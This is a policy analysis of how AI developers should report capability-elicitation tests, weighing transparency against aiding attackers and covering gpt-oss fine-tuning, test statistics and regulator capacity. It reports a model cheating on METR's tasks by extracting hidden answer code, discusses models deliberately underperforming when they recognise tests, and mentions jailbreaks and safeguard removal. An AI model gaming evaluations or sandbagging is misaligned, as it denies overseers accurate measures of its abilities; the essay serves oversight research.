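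The guidance also lets disclosure depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that developers should reveal more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has crossed a threshold, developers might publish little beyond the overall risk level. This makes sense, because the claim that a model lacks an ability needs more proof, and methods for eliciting capabilities from a weak model are less dangerous. But if the testers missed something, the developer would be publishing methods for a model that is more dangerous than the developer thinks.

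### Rating each item

The table lists items a developer might report about a biology or cyber test, with a rating for each. The ratings are judgments about what a reader could do with each item, since direct measurements are lacking.

| Item | Gives attackers a method | Draws attention to a route | Spoils the test | Helps rivals or hostile states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | None | Low, unless the model is unusually vulnerable | None | None |
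| Active safeguards and number of refusals | Low | Low | None | None |
| Details of how testers got past safeguards | High | High | Low | Low |
| Attempt count and scoring rule | Very low | Low | None | Very low |
| Token and time limits | Very low | Low | None | Low |
| Staff hours | None | Very low | None | Very low |
| Number of spurious failures, restarts and confidence intervals | None | None | None | None |
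| General account of prompt design | Low | Low | None | Low |
| Full prompts | Moderate; high if they contain expert detail | Moderate | High if they include test questions | Moderate |
| Tools and general scaffold design | Low | Low | None | Low |
| Scaffold code | Moderate; high for cyber | Moderate | Low | High |
| Outline of the agent's environment | Low | Low | Low; high for an exact copy | Low |
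| General account of fine-tuning | Low | Moderate | None | Low |
| Training settings | Moderate | Low | None | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning dataset for biology | High | High | High if it overlaps with the test | High |
| Score gains under other conditions | Low | Moderate | None | Moderate |

Publishing how much each method raised a model's score is riskier than publishing other statistics, because it shows attackers which methods are worth their time. For example, "better tools added 20 points" is more useful to an attacker than "the team worked for eight weeks". A developer could reduce the risk by reporting gains for broad categories, such as tools or fine-tuning, without naming the particular tool or dataset.

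Scaffold code gets a higher rating for cyber tests because an attacker could run it directly against a real network. In biology, an attacker would still have to do laboratory work, even with a good scaffold.

### What OpenAI published about its worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

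*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which imitated an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests but made little difference to its hacking. The fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and no version beat o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, so these results supported the decision to release gpt-oss.

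OpenAI published its assumptions about the attacker, the general training method, the types of data and tools, the scores before and after training, and several approaches that hadn't helped. It didn't release the fine-tuned models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also gave outside reviewers non-public details about the datasets, methods and scaffolds.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that describing the procedure could inform attackers. They decided this concern didn't outweigh the benefits of transparency because they were sharing only high-level details. They don't say which details they left out as too dangerous. They may have left some out for commercial reasons, since they used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

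Publishing the number of attempts a model needs gives attackers little help. For example, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Reviewers can see from this how far the model was from reliable success, while an attacker learns mainly that repeated attempts would be expensive and likely to be noticed on a live system.

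The paper's list of limitations is more sensitive because it names types of data, scaffolds and training that OpenAI didn't try and that might have raised the scores. Reviewers need this list to judge the elicitation gap, but an attacker could use it to decide what to try.

OpenAI also named several public datasets that it used for the biology training, although such information would stay private under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. OpenAI is a founding member of the Forum, so even members seem to treat the guidance as flexible.

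### Publishing measurements without the tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It studies how public posts influence the sources that AI search tools cite, which is useful to anyone who wants to manipulate their answers. It withholds its templates for generating content and any other tools that would directly make manipulation easier, but aggregate measurements may be released after a review so that others can check the findings.

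The researchers give three reasons for publishing the study. Companies already sell this kind of search manipulation, so the threat isn't new. The measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how. And without the measurements, researchers and policymakers couldn't tell how serious the problem is. These arguments are convincing for search manipulation but weaker for biological weapons, where there is no comparable open market and a single success could be catastrophic.

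MLCommons, an industry consortium, has had to decide what to disclose about weapons for its benchmark of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats every disclosure as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It also takes into account whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, because publishing information does less damage if they mainly lack materials.

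For weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons expects to publish only results that combine all the systems it tested, because it concluded that the need for specialised knowledge is a barrier to these weapons. Readers won't learn which system is easiest to misuse. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny but expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons applied this hazard-by-hazard approach to test results, but it would also work for elicitation methods.

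### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

If a published method turns out to be dangerous, a company that sells access to its model can patch or withdraw the model, or watch for people using the method. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

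Open weights also make a published method easier to copy. Elicitation methods often don't transfer between models, but an attacker who downloads an open model has the same model the developer tested, so complete instructions should work with little adaptation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version widely, including with people who couldn't have followed the instructions themselves.

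Publishing methods for closed models could also lead to misuse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. A method published for a closed model might soon work, with some changes, on an open model of similar ability.

Delaying publication doesn't prevent the misuse of open models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. But a fix to an open model doesn't reach the copies people already have, and those copies will still work after 12 months.

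The objection can hold even without proof that publication has already caused harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button" and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. If the possible harm is severe and permanent, even a small chance of it may justify secrecy.

But a mistakenly low score from weak testing is also worse for an open model, because the developer can't add safeguards after release as it could with a closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important, and McCaslin and colleagues consider thorough reporting especially critical for open-weight models for the same reason. The best time for reviewers to see the methods is therefore before release, when their criticism can still change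 the decision.

### What attackers can work out for themselves

Skilled attackers don't need a developer to tell them about common methods. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.AI, one of their two organisations, releases open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the cost of computing is a real obstacle.

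This argument is strongest for attackers who have both money and expertise. A detailed recipe would most help people who have the computing power but not the skill, such as a wealthy group that can rent hardware but has never trained a model. The decision depends heavily on how many such groups exist, which is hard to estimate.

The argument also fails for specialist data, which even an expert may be unable to recreate cheaply. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes an experiment with a biological AI model whose training data excluded a category of virus data. Fine-tuning the model on data from that category improved its predictions about similar data it hadn't seen. Some developers filter hazardous biology out of their training data as a safeguard, and a published fine-tuning dataset could let others train the model on the kind of data that was removed.

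### What secrecy costs reviewers and defenders

Reviewers improved OpenAI's study because they saw more than the public did. METR received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an earlier fine-tuned model (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data that more closely matched an important biology test and reported how often the model refused. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers.

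These improvements came from confidential access, so they don't show that OpenAI needed to publish the details. But only three outside parties (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) reviewed the method, and OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. Reed and colleagues argue that sharing more details with a wider pool of reviewers would help the field, partly because developers sometimes test under severe time pressure.

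Secrecy can also slow work on safeguards. Some researchers have found that filtering training data greatly reduces a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seemed to make little difference. Casper and colleagues explain that such results are hard to compare because model reports often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing the filtering took. Publishing those figures would not help an attacker much.

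The risk of misuse can't justify keeping every detail of a safety test secret. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them with METR. Publishing a threshold score would let the public see how a developer makes its decisions without showing an attacker how to reach that score.

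### Separating the sensitive parts

Developers can often remove the dangerous part of a document and publish the rest. The team behind WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, filtered out the most sensitive information before releasing it, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* similarly proposes limits on a narrow subset of newly created biological data, while most of the rest stays open. STREAM also lets developers leave out sensitive details that an independent body has seen.

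Separating the method from the dangerous details is harder for cyber tests than for biology tests. In a biology test, the danger is often in the data, which the developer can withhold while still describing the scaffold. In a cyber test, the scaffold itself may be what makes the model effective, and the same features help defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A developer could still publish the general design and keep the code private, but reviewers couldn't then check whether the code worked properly.

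A developer that wants to hide weak testing could also call its whole method hazardous and withhold more than safety requires. Given the ratings in the table, if a developer withholds its attempt counts or staff hours on safety grounds, a regulator should ask it to explain how an attacker could use them.

### Where the evidence is missing

Neither the Frontier Model Forum's guidance nor OpenAI's explanation of its own choices gives an example of an attacker who benefited from a published evaluation. There is good evidence that people alter open models for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But this doesn't show where those people learned their methods, or whether a developer's test report would have helped them.

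The virus experiment comes closest to direct evidence about fine-tuning data, but it measured how well a model made predictions, not whether a person could use the model to do more harm.

Researchers could test the risk more directly by giving several teams the same open model, budget and time, but different information. One team would get nothing, another only the effort statistics, a third a general description of the methods and a fourth the full recipe. The researchers could then estimate how much each level of disclosure helps by comparing how much each team improved the model on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. Without such experiments, the lack of known cases in which published methods helped attackers is only weak reassurance, because attackers rarely reveal which documents they used.

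## Can summary statistics replace full prompts and recipes?

Summary statistics can only partly replace full prompts and recipes. Developers can disclose effort statistics, such as attempts, tokens, staff hours and score gains, without giving attackers a method or rivals a scaffold. These statistics can show how much the testers did and how often the model succeeded, but not whether the testers did the right things.

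### A minimal public form

The form below leaves out the wording of prompts, the scaffold's code and the contents of the fine-tuning data. Its entries describe an imaginary cyber test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 200 on each of 40 tasks, each from a fresh start |
| Success by attempt | Number of successes for every task, such as 4 out of 200 on task 17 |
| Scoring rule | Credit for full solutions only; 31 runs that broke the rules count as failures |
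| Tokens and cost | 2.4 billion tokens and $60,000 in total; 9% of runs reached the token limit |
| Staff hours | 480, including 200 spent repairing software |
| Scaffolds and prompts tried | 4 scaffolds and 35 prompts |
| Scale of fine-tuning | 5,000 examples and two training runs |
| Gain from each step | Tools 9 points, prompts 4, fine-tuning 1, all on practice tasks |

Careful testers would already have most of these numbers. In *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, advises outside evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it and how it affected the results.

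The gains in the last row are easy to overstate. If testers try 35 prompts on a set of questions and keep the best one, part of its lead on those questions is due to luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends tuning on one set of questions and taking the final score from another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The form should give the final score separately and show which set of questions the gains came from.

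*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) shows how useful such a table can be. Testers attacked an anonymised set of search data from two directions. They scored 93 hits in 153 hours on the first, or one every 1.6 hours, and none in 32 hours on the second. At the first rate, 32 hours would have produced about 20 hits, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the zero. But the testers also used only 36 million of the test's 591 million tokens on the second direction, and a reader can't tell from these numbers whether that attack is harder or the testers used a poor method for it.

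### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails every attempt at a task. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failures, the bound is 26%, because a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in one test out of twenty. For 300 failures, the bound is 1%. Both bounds are one-sided. The two-sided version in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 31% for ten failures, so a developer should state which version it used.

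Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported operations without a single death that the true risk could be as high as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients and is more than 30. If an AI developer reports "no successes" without the number of attempts, readers can't do this calculation.

Even a long run of failures does not prove that a model cannot do a task. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the formula for the number of consecutive failures needed to support a claim that the success rate is below a chosen level, which is 299 for 1%. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries would still fail 299 times in a row about 22% of the time. A success rate just under 1% might also be enough for a patient attacker, since 100 tries at 1% give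 a 63% chance of at least one success.

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests for harmful outputs and explains how testers can miscount trials. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting the whole procedure again with nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

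Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If 300 prompts come in families of 25 that share a template, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the set carries about as much information as 88 independent prompts. By a rough estimate, this raises the upper bound from 1% to a little over 3%. For a more accurate figure, Kaur recommends a statistical model that accounts for the correlation directly.

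Developers also need to count successes and attempts in the same units. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't report how many were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would get a harmful answer. In a preliminary review of nine developers' public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

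### From a few successes to an attacker's chances

If the model succeeds occasionally, readers will want to know what someone with more patience could achieve. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed the standard estimate. Let *n* be the number of attempts and *c* the number that succeeded. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in *k* tries is therefore:

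1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

On task 17 in the form, the model succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once is 2% in one attempt, 18.7% in ten and 68.7% in fifty. The form also gives the average cost of a run as $7.50 ($60,000 divided by 8,000 runs). An attacker could therefore make fifty attempts for $375 and have about a two-in-three chance of success, which is much more worrying than a 2% score.

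Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.02)^50, which gives 63.6%, is biased. Both this estimate and the unbiased one are rough, because four successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, or 24% to 92% over fifty tries. When there are no successes, both formulas give 0% for any number of tries, so readers should use the upper bound of the range instead.

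*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimate requires the attempts to be independent draws from the model on the same prompt, and their number to be reasonably large compared with *k*. Some scaffolds break the independence condition by design. For example, the search method in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) generates a whole batch of attempts in one run. This makes the estimate slightly biased, though the researchers doubt that the bias matters much for their results.

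The estimate also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 77.5% of programming problems when automatic tests picked the best of 100 tries. When the researchers instead picked the try to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A figure of the higher kind is more suitable for hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether a try worked, than for laboratory protocols.

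The form includes successes on every task because an average can hide a dangerous capability. *Planning In Natural Language* gives an invented test with three problems. Suppose one model solves them 0.1%, 70% and 90% of the time, and another 5%, 10% and 25% of the time. With one try each, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 tries, the first gets 67% and the second 84%, because the first model almost never solves the hardest problem. A reader who saw only the one-try averages would worry more about the first model, even though the second does better with 20 tries. This is a good example of a problem that NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI testing warns about, which is that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance.

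### Rising scores and plateaus

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate how to report score gains with invented results for a fictional model:

| Scaffold | Limits | Scoring | Mean score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) |
| Improved | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) |
| Improved | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) |

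The score rose at each step, and the last step added the most, so testers who stopped here had probably not found the model's limit. The differences between these scores could easily change a decision. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. With that threshold, the developer would clear the model based on either of the first two rows, but not the third.

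It is also easy to read too much into each gain in the table. The score rose 5.3 points with the improved scaffold, but if the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the scaffold may have had no effect. The final 11.1-point gain followed two simultaneous changes, higher limits and a switch from the mean of five runs to the best of five. Taking the best of five raises a score even if the extra tokens don't help. A developer should change one thing at a time or acknowledge that it can't separate the effects.

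A plateau is harder to interpret than a rise. If better prompts add four points, then one, then none, more work on prompts is unlikely to help much, but readers learn very little about whether other kinds of methods would. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's last three increases in reasoning effort with the Standard harness added 16, then 4.5, then 3.4 points, ending at 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model reached 98.6%, though a reader could reasonably have concluded from the Standard results that its limit was somewhere in the sixties.

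Reporting the number of scaffolds tried helps a little, because a plateau across four different scaffolds is better evidence than a plateau within one. But the number doesn't show how different the scaffolds were. Broad labels, such as "keeps reasoning between steps" or "can run code", would let readers notice what was missing without seeing any code.

### One set of runs, three scores

The form should include the scoring rule because the same runs can support very different conclusions under different rules. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies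 that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

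The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although every estimate comes from the same testing effort. A reader could not have learned of this difference from the number of attempts, tokens and staff hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would put Sol far ahead of both.

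None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may hide an ability the model would have shown if it had done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with programming work it never did. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

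METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Readers would need to see that wording to judge whether a clearer instruction might have prevented the cheating. Still, METR told the public a great deal in a short post without releasing the tasks or transcripts. A developer could do the same by reporting how many runs involved rule-breaking and what the score would be under each treatment of those runs.

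### How developers could game the numbers

Effort statistics count wasted work as well as useful work. The form lists repair hours separately, but it can't show whether the other 280 hours went into good ideas.

The problem would get worse if regulators set targets. A rule that required 200 attempts, 30 prompts and 400 staff hours would give developers a reason to reach those numbers as cheaply as possible. This is a prediction, since none of the laws and bills in California, New York, the EU or Congress sets such targets, but the ways to do it are easy to see:

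- Testers could run hundreds of attempts with so little randomness that the model gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best with a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single try and 0.8 when it had 100, because varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. Three hundred near-copies of one failure would give an upper bound of 1% that is correct for that setting and useless for predicting what an attacker with a better setting could do.
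- They could try 35 prompts that differ by a few words.
- They could finish with several weak ideas they expect to add nothing, which would make the scores appear to have reached a plateau.
- They could start from a deliberately poor baseline, so that ordinary prompts and tools seem to produce an impressive gain.

A ban on false statements would rule out invented numbers but not these tricks, because every number would be true. Precise definitions would prevent some of the tricks. For example, the form could count an attempt only if it starts afresh. It could also require developers to report the temperature with the number of attempts, and the range of scores across prompts with the number of prompts. If 35 prompts all scored within a point of each other, they were probably near-copies, or the wording didn't matter. McCaslin and colleagues similarly replaced vague questions with concrete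 ones in STREAM to address superficial compliance.

A developer could also write down its testing plan before it starts, including which methods it intends to try and when it will stop. That would make it harder to pick a stopping point afterwards that makes the results look good. But the plan could be weak, even if the developer follows it. Regulators would do best to require summary statistics without setting minimums, so that a small team with an effective method has no reason to pad its numbers.

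### What no number on the form reveals

Summary statistics can look sound even when the prompt is poor. If ambiguous instructions cause all 300 failures, the upper bound will still be 1%. NAAIMES points out that testing a model with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what it could do with a good one. Spurious failures, such as formatting errors and subtle refusals, can also be hard to detect from overall scores without the transcripts.

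Kaur explains why the quality of a testing method matters more than the quantity of testing. If a campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If a blunter campaign would succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five independent failures would lower the odds by a factor of only about 7.6. These rates are invented, but they show how five campaigns can provide weaker evidence than one, even though the five would look more thorough on a form that lists only effort.

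Developers could address this directly by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and publishing how often the procedure reveals it. METR's suggested test with a password-protected model works on the same principle. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report this rate. This rate would be a better addition to the form than any further measure of effort, though developers would also need to estimate how often the procedure gives a false alarm.

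This check would not reliably catch a model that underperforms on purpose. If the reference model tries its best and the new model recognises the test and holds back, the procedure will look more effective than it is. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because 300 failures caused by the same policy of holding back amount to little more than one observation.

Transcripts give outsiders a better chance than summary statistics do of noticing that a model behaves differently in tests. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and found passages about the evaluation environment, which an attempt count could not have revealed. But even transcripts can't rule out such behavior, because it may occur without any reference to the test.

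### Which claims need the full material

Summary statistics are strongest as evidence about the test the developer ran. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the capabilities were elicited. The form outlines that configuration, but a reader also has to know whether the configuration was a good one before drawing conclusions about the model itself.

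| Claim | Are statistics enough? | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely solved these tasks in this test | Yes, with the scoring rule and a count of independent attempts | – |
| A few more tries would not have changed the result | Yes, for numbers of tries within the range tested | – |
| The testing was rushed | Often, if the hours or attempts are very low | – |
| Further work on the same methods would have added little | Partly, if gains on separate questions had levelled off | Broad descriptions of the methods |
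| The prompts were clear and the tools worked | No | Prompts, scaffold and transcripts |
| The fine-tuning suited the task | No | A description of the data, and preferably samples |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | No | Transcripts, raw reasoning and further experiments, which may still not settle it |
| Another team can repeat the test | No | Prompts, code, settings, and the fine-tuned model or its data |
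| Nobody could get a much higher score | No | Even the full material can't prove this |

The gaps in the table matter most when a developer uses a low score to avoid adding safeguards. The developer needs to show that its prompts and tools were good enough, and summary statistics don't show that. They are more useful to a critic, who may need only one suspicious number to challenge the result. If a developer made three attempts per task, or stopped while its scores were still climbing, an outsider can object without seeing the prompts.

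NAAIMES takes a similar view of test results, describing summary statistics as useful for headline comparisons but "insufficient on their own". It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of what happened in the test environment, along with the exact settings and code version. A developer could publish only the form and still let someone else check it against the logs in confidence. But if the developer deleted the logs, nobody could find out whether 300 failures came from a weak model or a broken prompt.

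## What does confidential disclosure to a regulator add, and what does it lose?

Confidential disclosure lets a regulator read the prompts, code and transcripts that summary statistics leave out, without revealing them to attackers or rivals. The regulator can then find, for example, that a reassuring score came from a test in which the model's search tool was broken. But if officials miss the fault, or notice it and do nothing, outsiders don't have the evidence to correct them.

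### What officials can do with the full material

Suppose a developer reports that 9% of its runs on a cyber test reached the token limit. An official with the transcripts could see whether the model was close to a solution when those runs stopped. The official could also check whether the prompts and fine-tuning data suited the task.

Officials can also ask follow-up questions. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests covered safety, security and independent evaluations. In November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents and about reports that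 new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Commission can interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Interviews could be especially useful for judging elicitation, because an evaluator may remember a promising method that the team dropped for lack of time and that isn't in the files.

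Only a body with several companies' files can compare developers well. If one company found that letting a model run code added 15 points on a hacking test, and another tested a similar model without that tool, an official would know to ask the second company why it left the tool out. But the question could reveal the first company's method, so officials would have to keep such questions general.

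METR has already compared companies in this way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) opened their strongest internal models to METR, which reviewed the risks of using such models inside the company. According to the same paper, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is good evidence that confidential access can improve safety work, though it concerns safeguards rather than elicitation, and the companies had volunteered.

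Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since a bad finding hurts them less if the public doesn't hear about it. For the same reason, confidentiality gives them less incentive to fix the problem.

### How many people would read the files?

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the regulators discussed so far, but a small staff to use them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

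Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined 71 people in the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. These posts are probably for the 38 extra people AP describes as a new team. If so, most of them had not started when the office gained its powers.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on what the office tries to do. METR estimated that a small, experienced team could carry out its evaluation method in about a month. If 12 of the 36 worked in teams of four, they could complete about 36 evaluations a year. That would allow the office to spot-check the most important tests, but not to re-examine every test of every model. The other 24 would have to handle model reports, incidents and everything else.

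Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

Outside experts can't fully make up for a shortage of staff. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. He also reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's work is growing because it now also supervises AI products that developers build on their own models.

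The American bodies are weaker in different ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has experience testing models, but it works with developers by agreement, so a company can stop cooperating. Its budget has also been modest. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It receives only summaries of companies' risk assessments, so even a large technical team there would have few methods to examine. New York's new office will sit within a financial regulator with long experience inspecting companies and keeping their secrets. Payments from large developers should make the office's funding more secure, but it has no track record of recruiting people who know how to elicit a model's capabilities.

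### Officials still depend on the company

A regulator mostly sees what the developer recorded and chose to send. In a November letter to EU leaders, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament said that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results, according to Uuk. The signatories want stricter enforcement, but their description is accurate for elicitation, because a developer writes its own account of how hard it tried to elicit capabilities.

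Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on internal deployments that outsiders may struggle to confirm what a company reports. They still think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. This deterrent offers little protection against weak testing, because a developer can describe weak tests truthfully.

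Officials could reduce this dependence by testing the model themselves. If they raised a score from 40% to 65% in two weeks, they would know that the developer's elicitation gap was at least 25 points, regardless of what the developer had disclosed. The Commission has the legal power to do this, but the offices in California and New York have no express power to demand a model for testing.

The Commission must also decide whom to check. Christoph explains that, under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, while others can expect more requests for information. This rewards companies for signing, but it also means that a signatory that gives few details about its elicitation may face fewer questions than a company that tested well but refused to sign.

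### A store of dangerous files

A regulator that collected every developer's fine-tuning recipes and jailbreak methods would be a more attractive target for attackers than any single company. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information security first among the things a government recipient needs. The other needs are technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence.

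Hackers have broken into public agencies' systems that held sensitive company files. The European Medicines Agency disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, and some of the documents later appeared online. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security plans from chemical facilities. The agency found no evidence that they took the files but warned the facilities that the hackers might have seen them.

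Other industries have ways of reducing this risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest encrypted transfers, accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and document rooms on the company's premises. They wrote with private evaluators in mind, but the same measures would work for officials. None of these measures stops a reviewer from taking what they learned at one company to the next, a risk the paper also lists.

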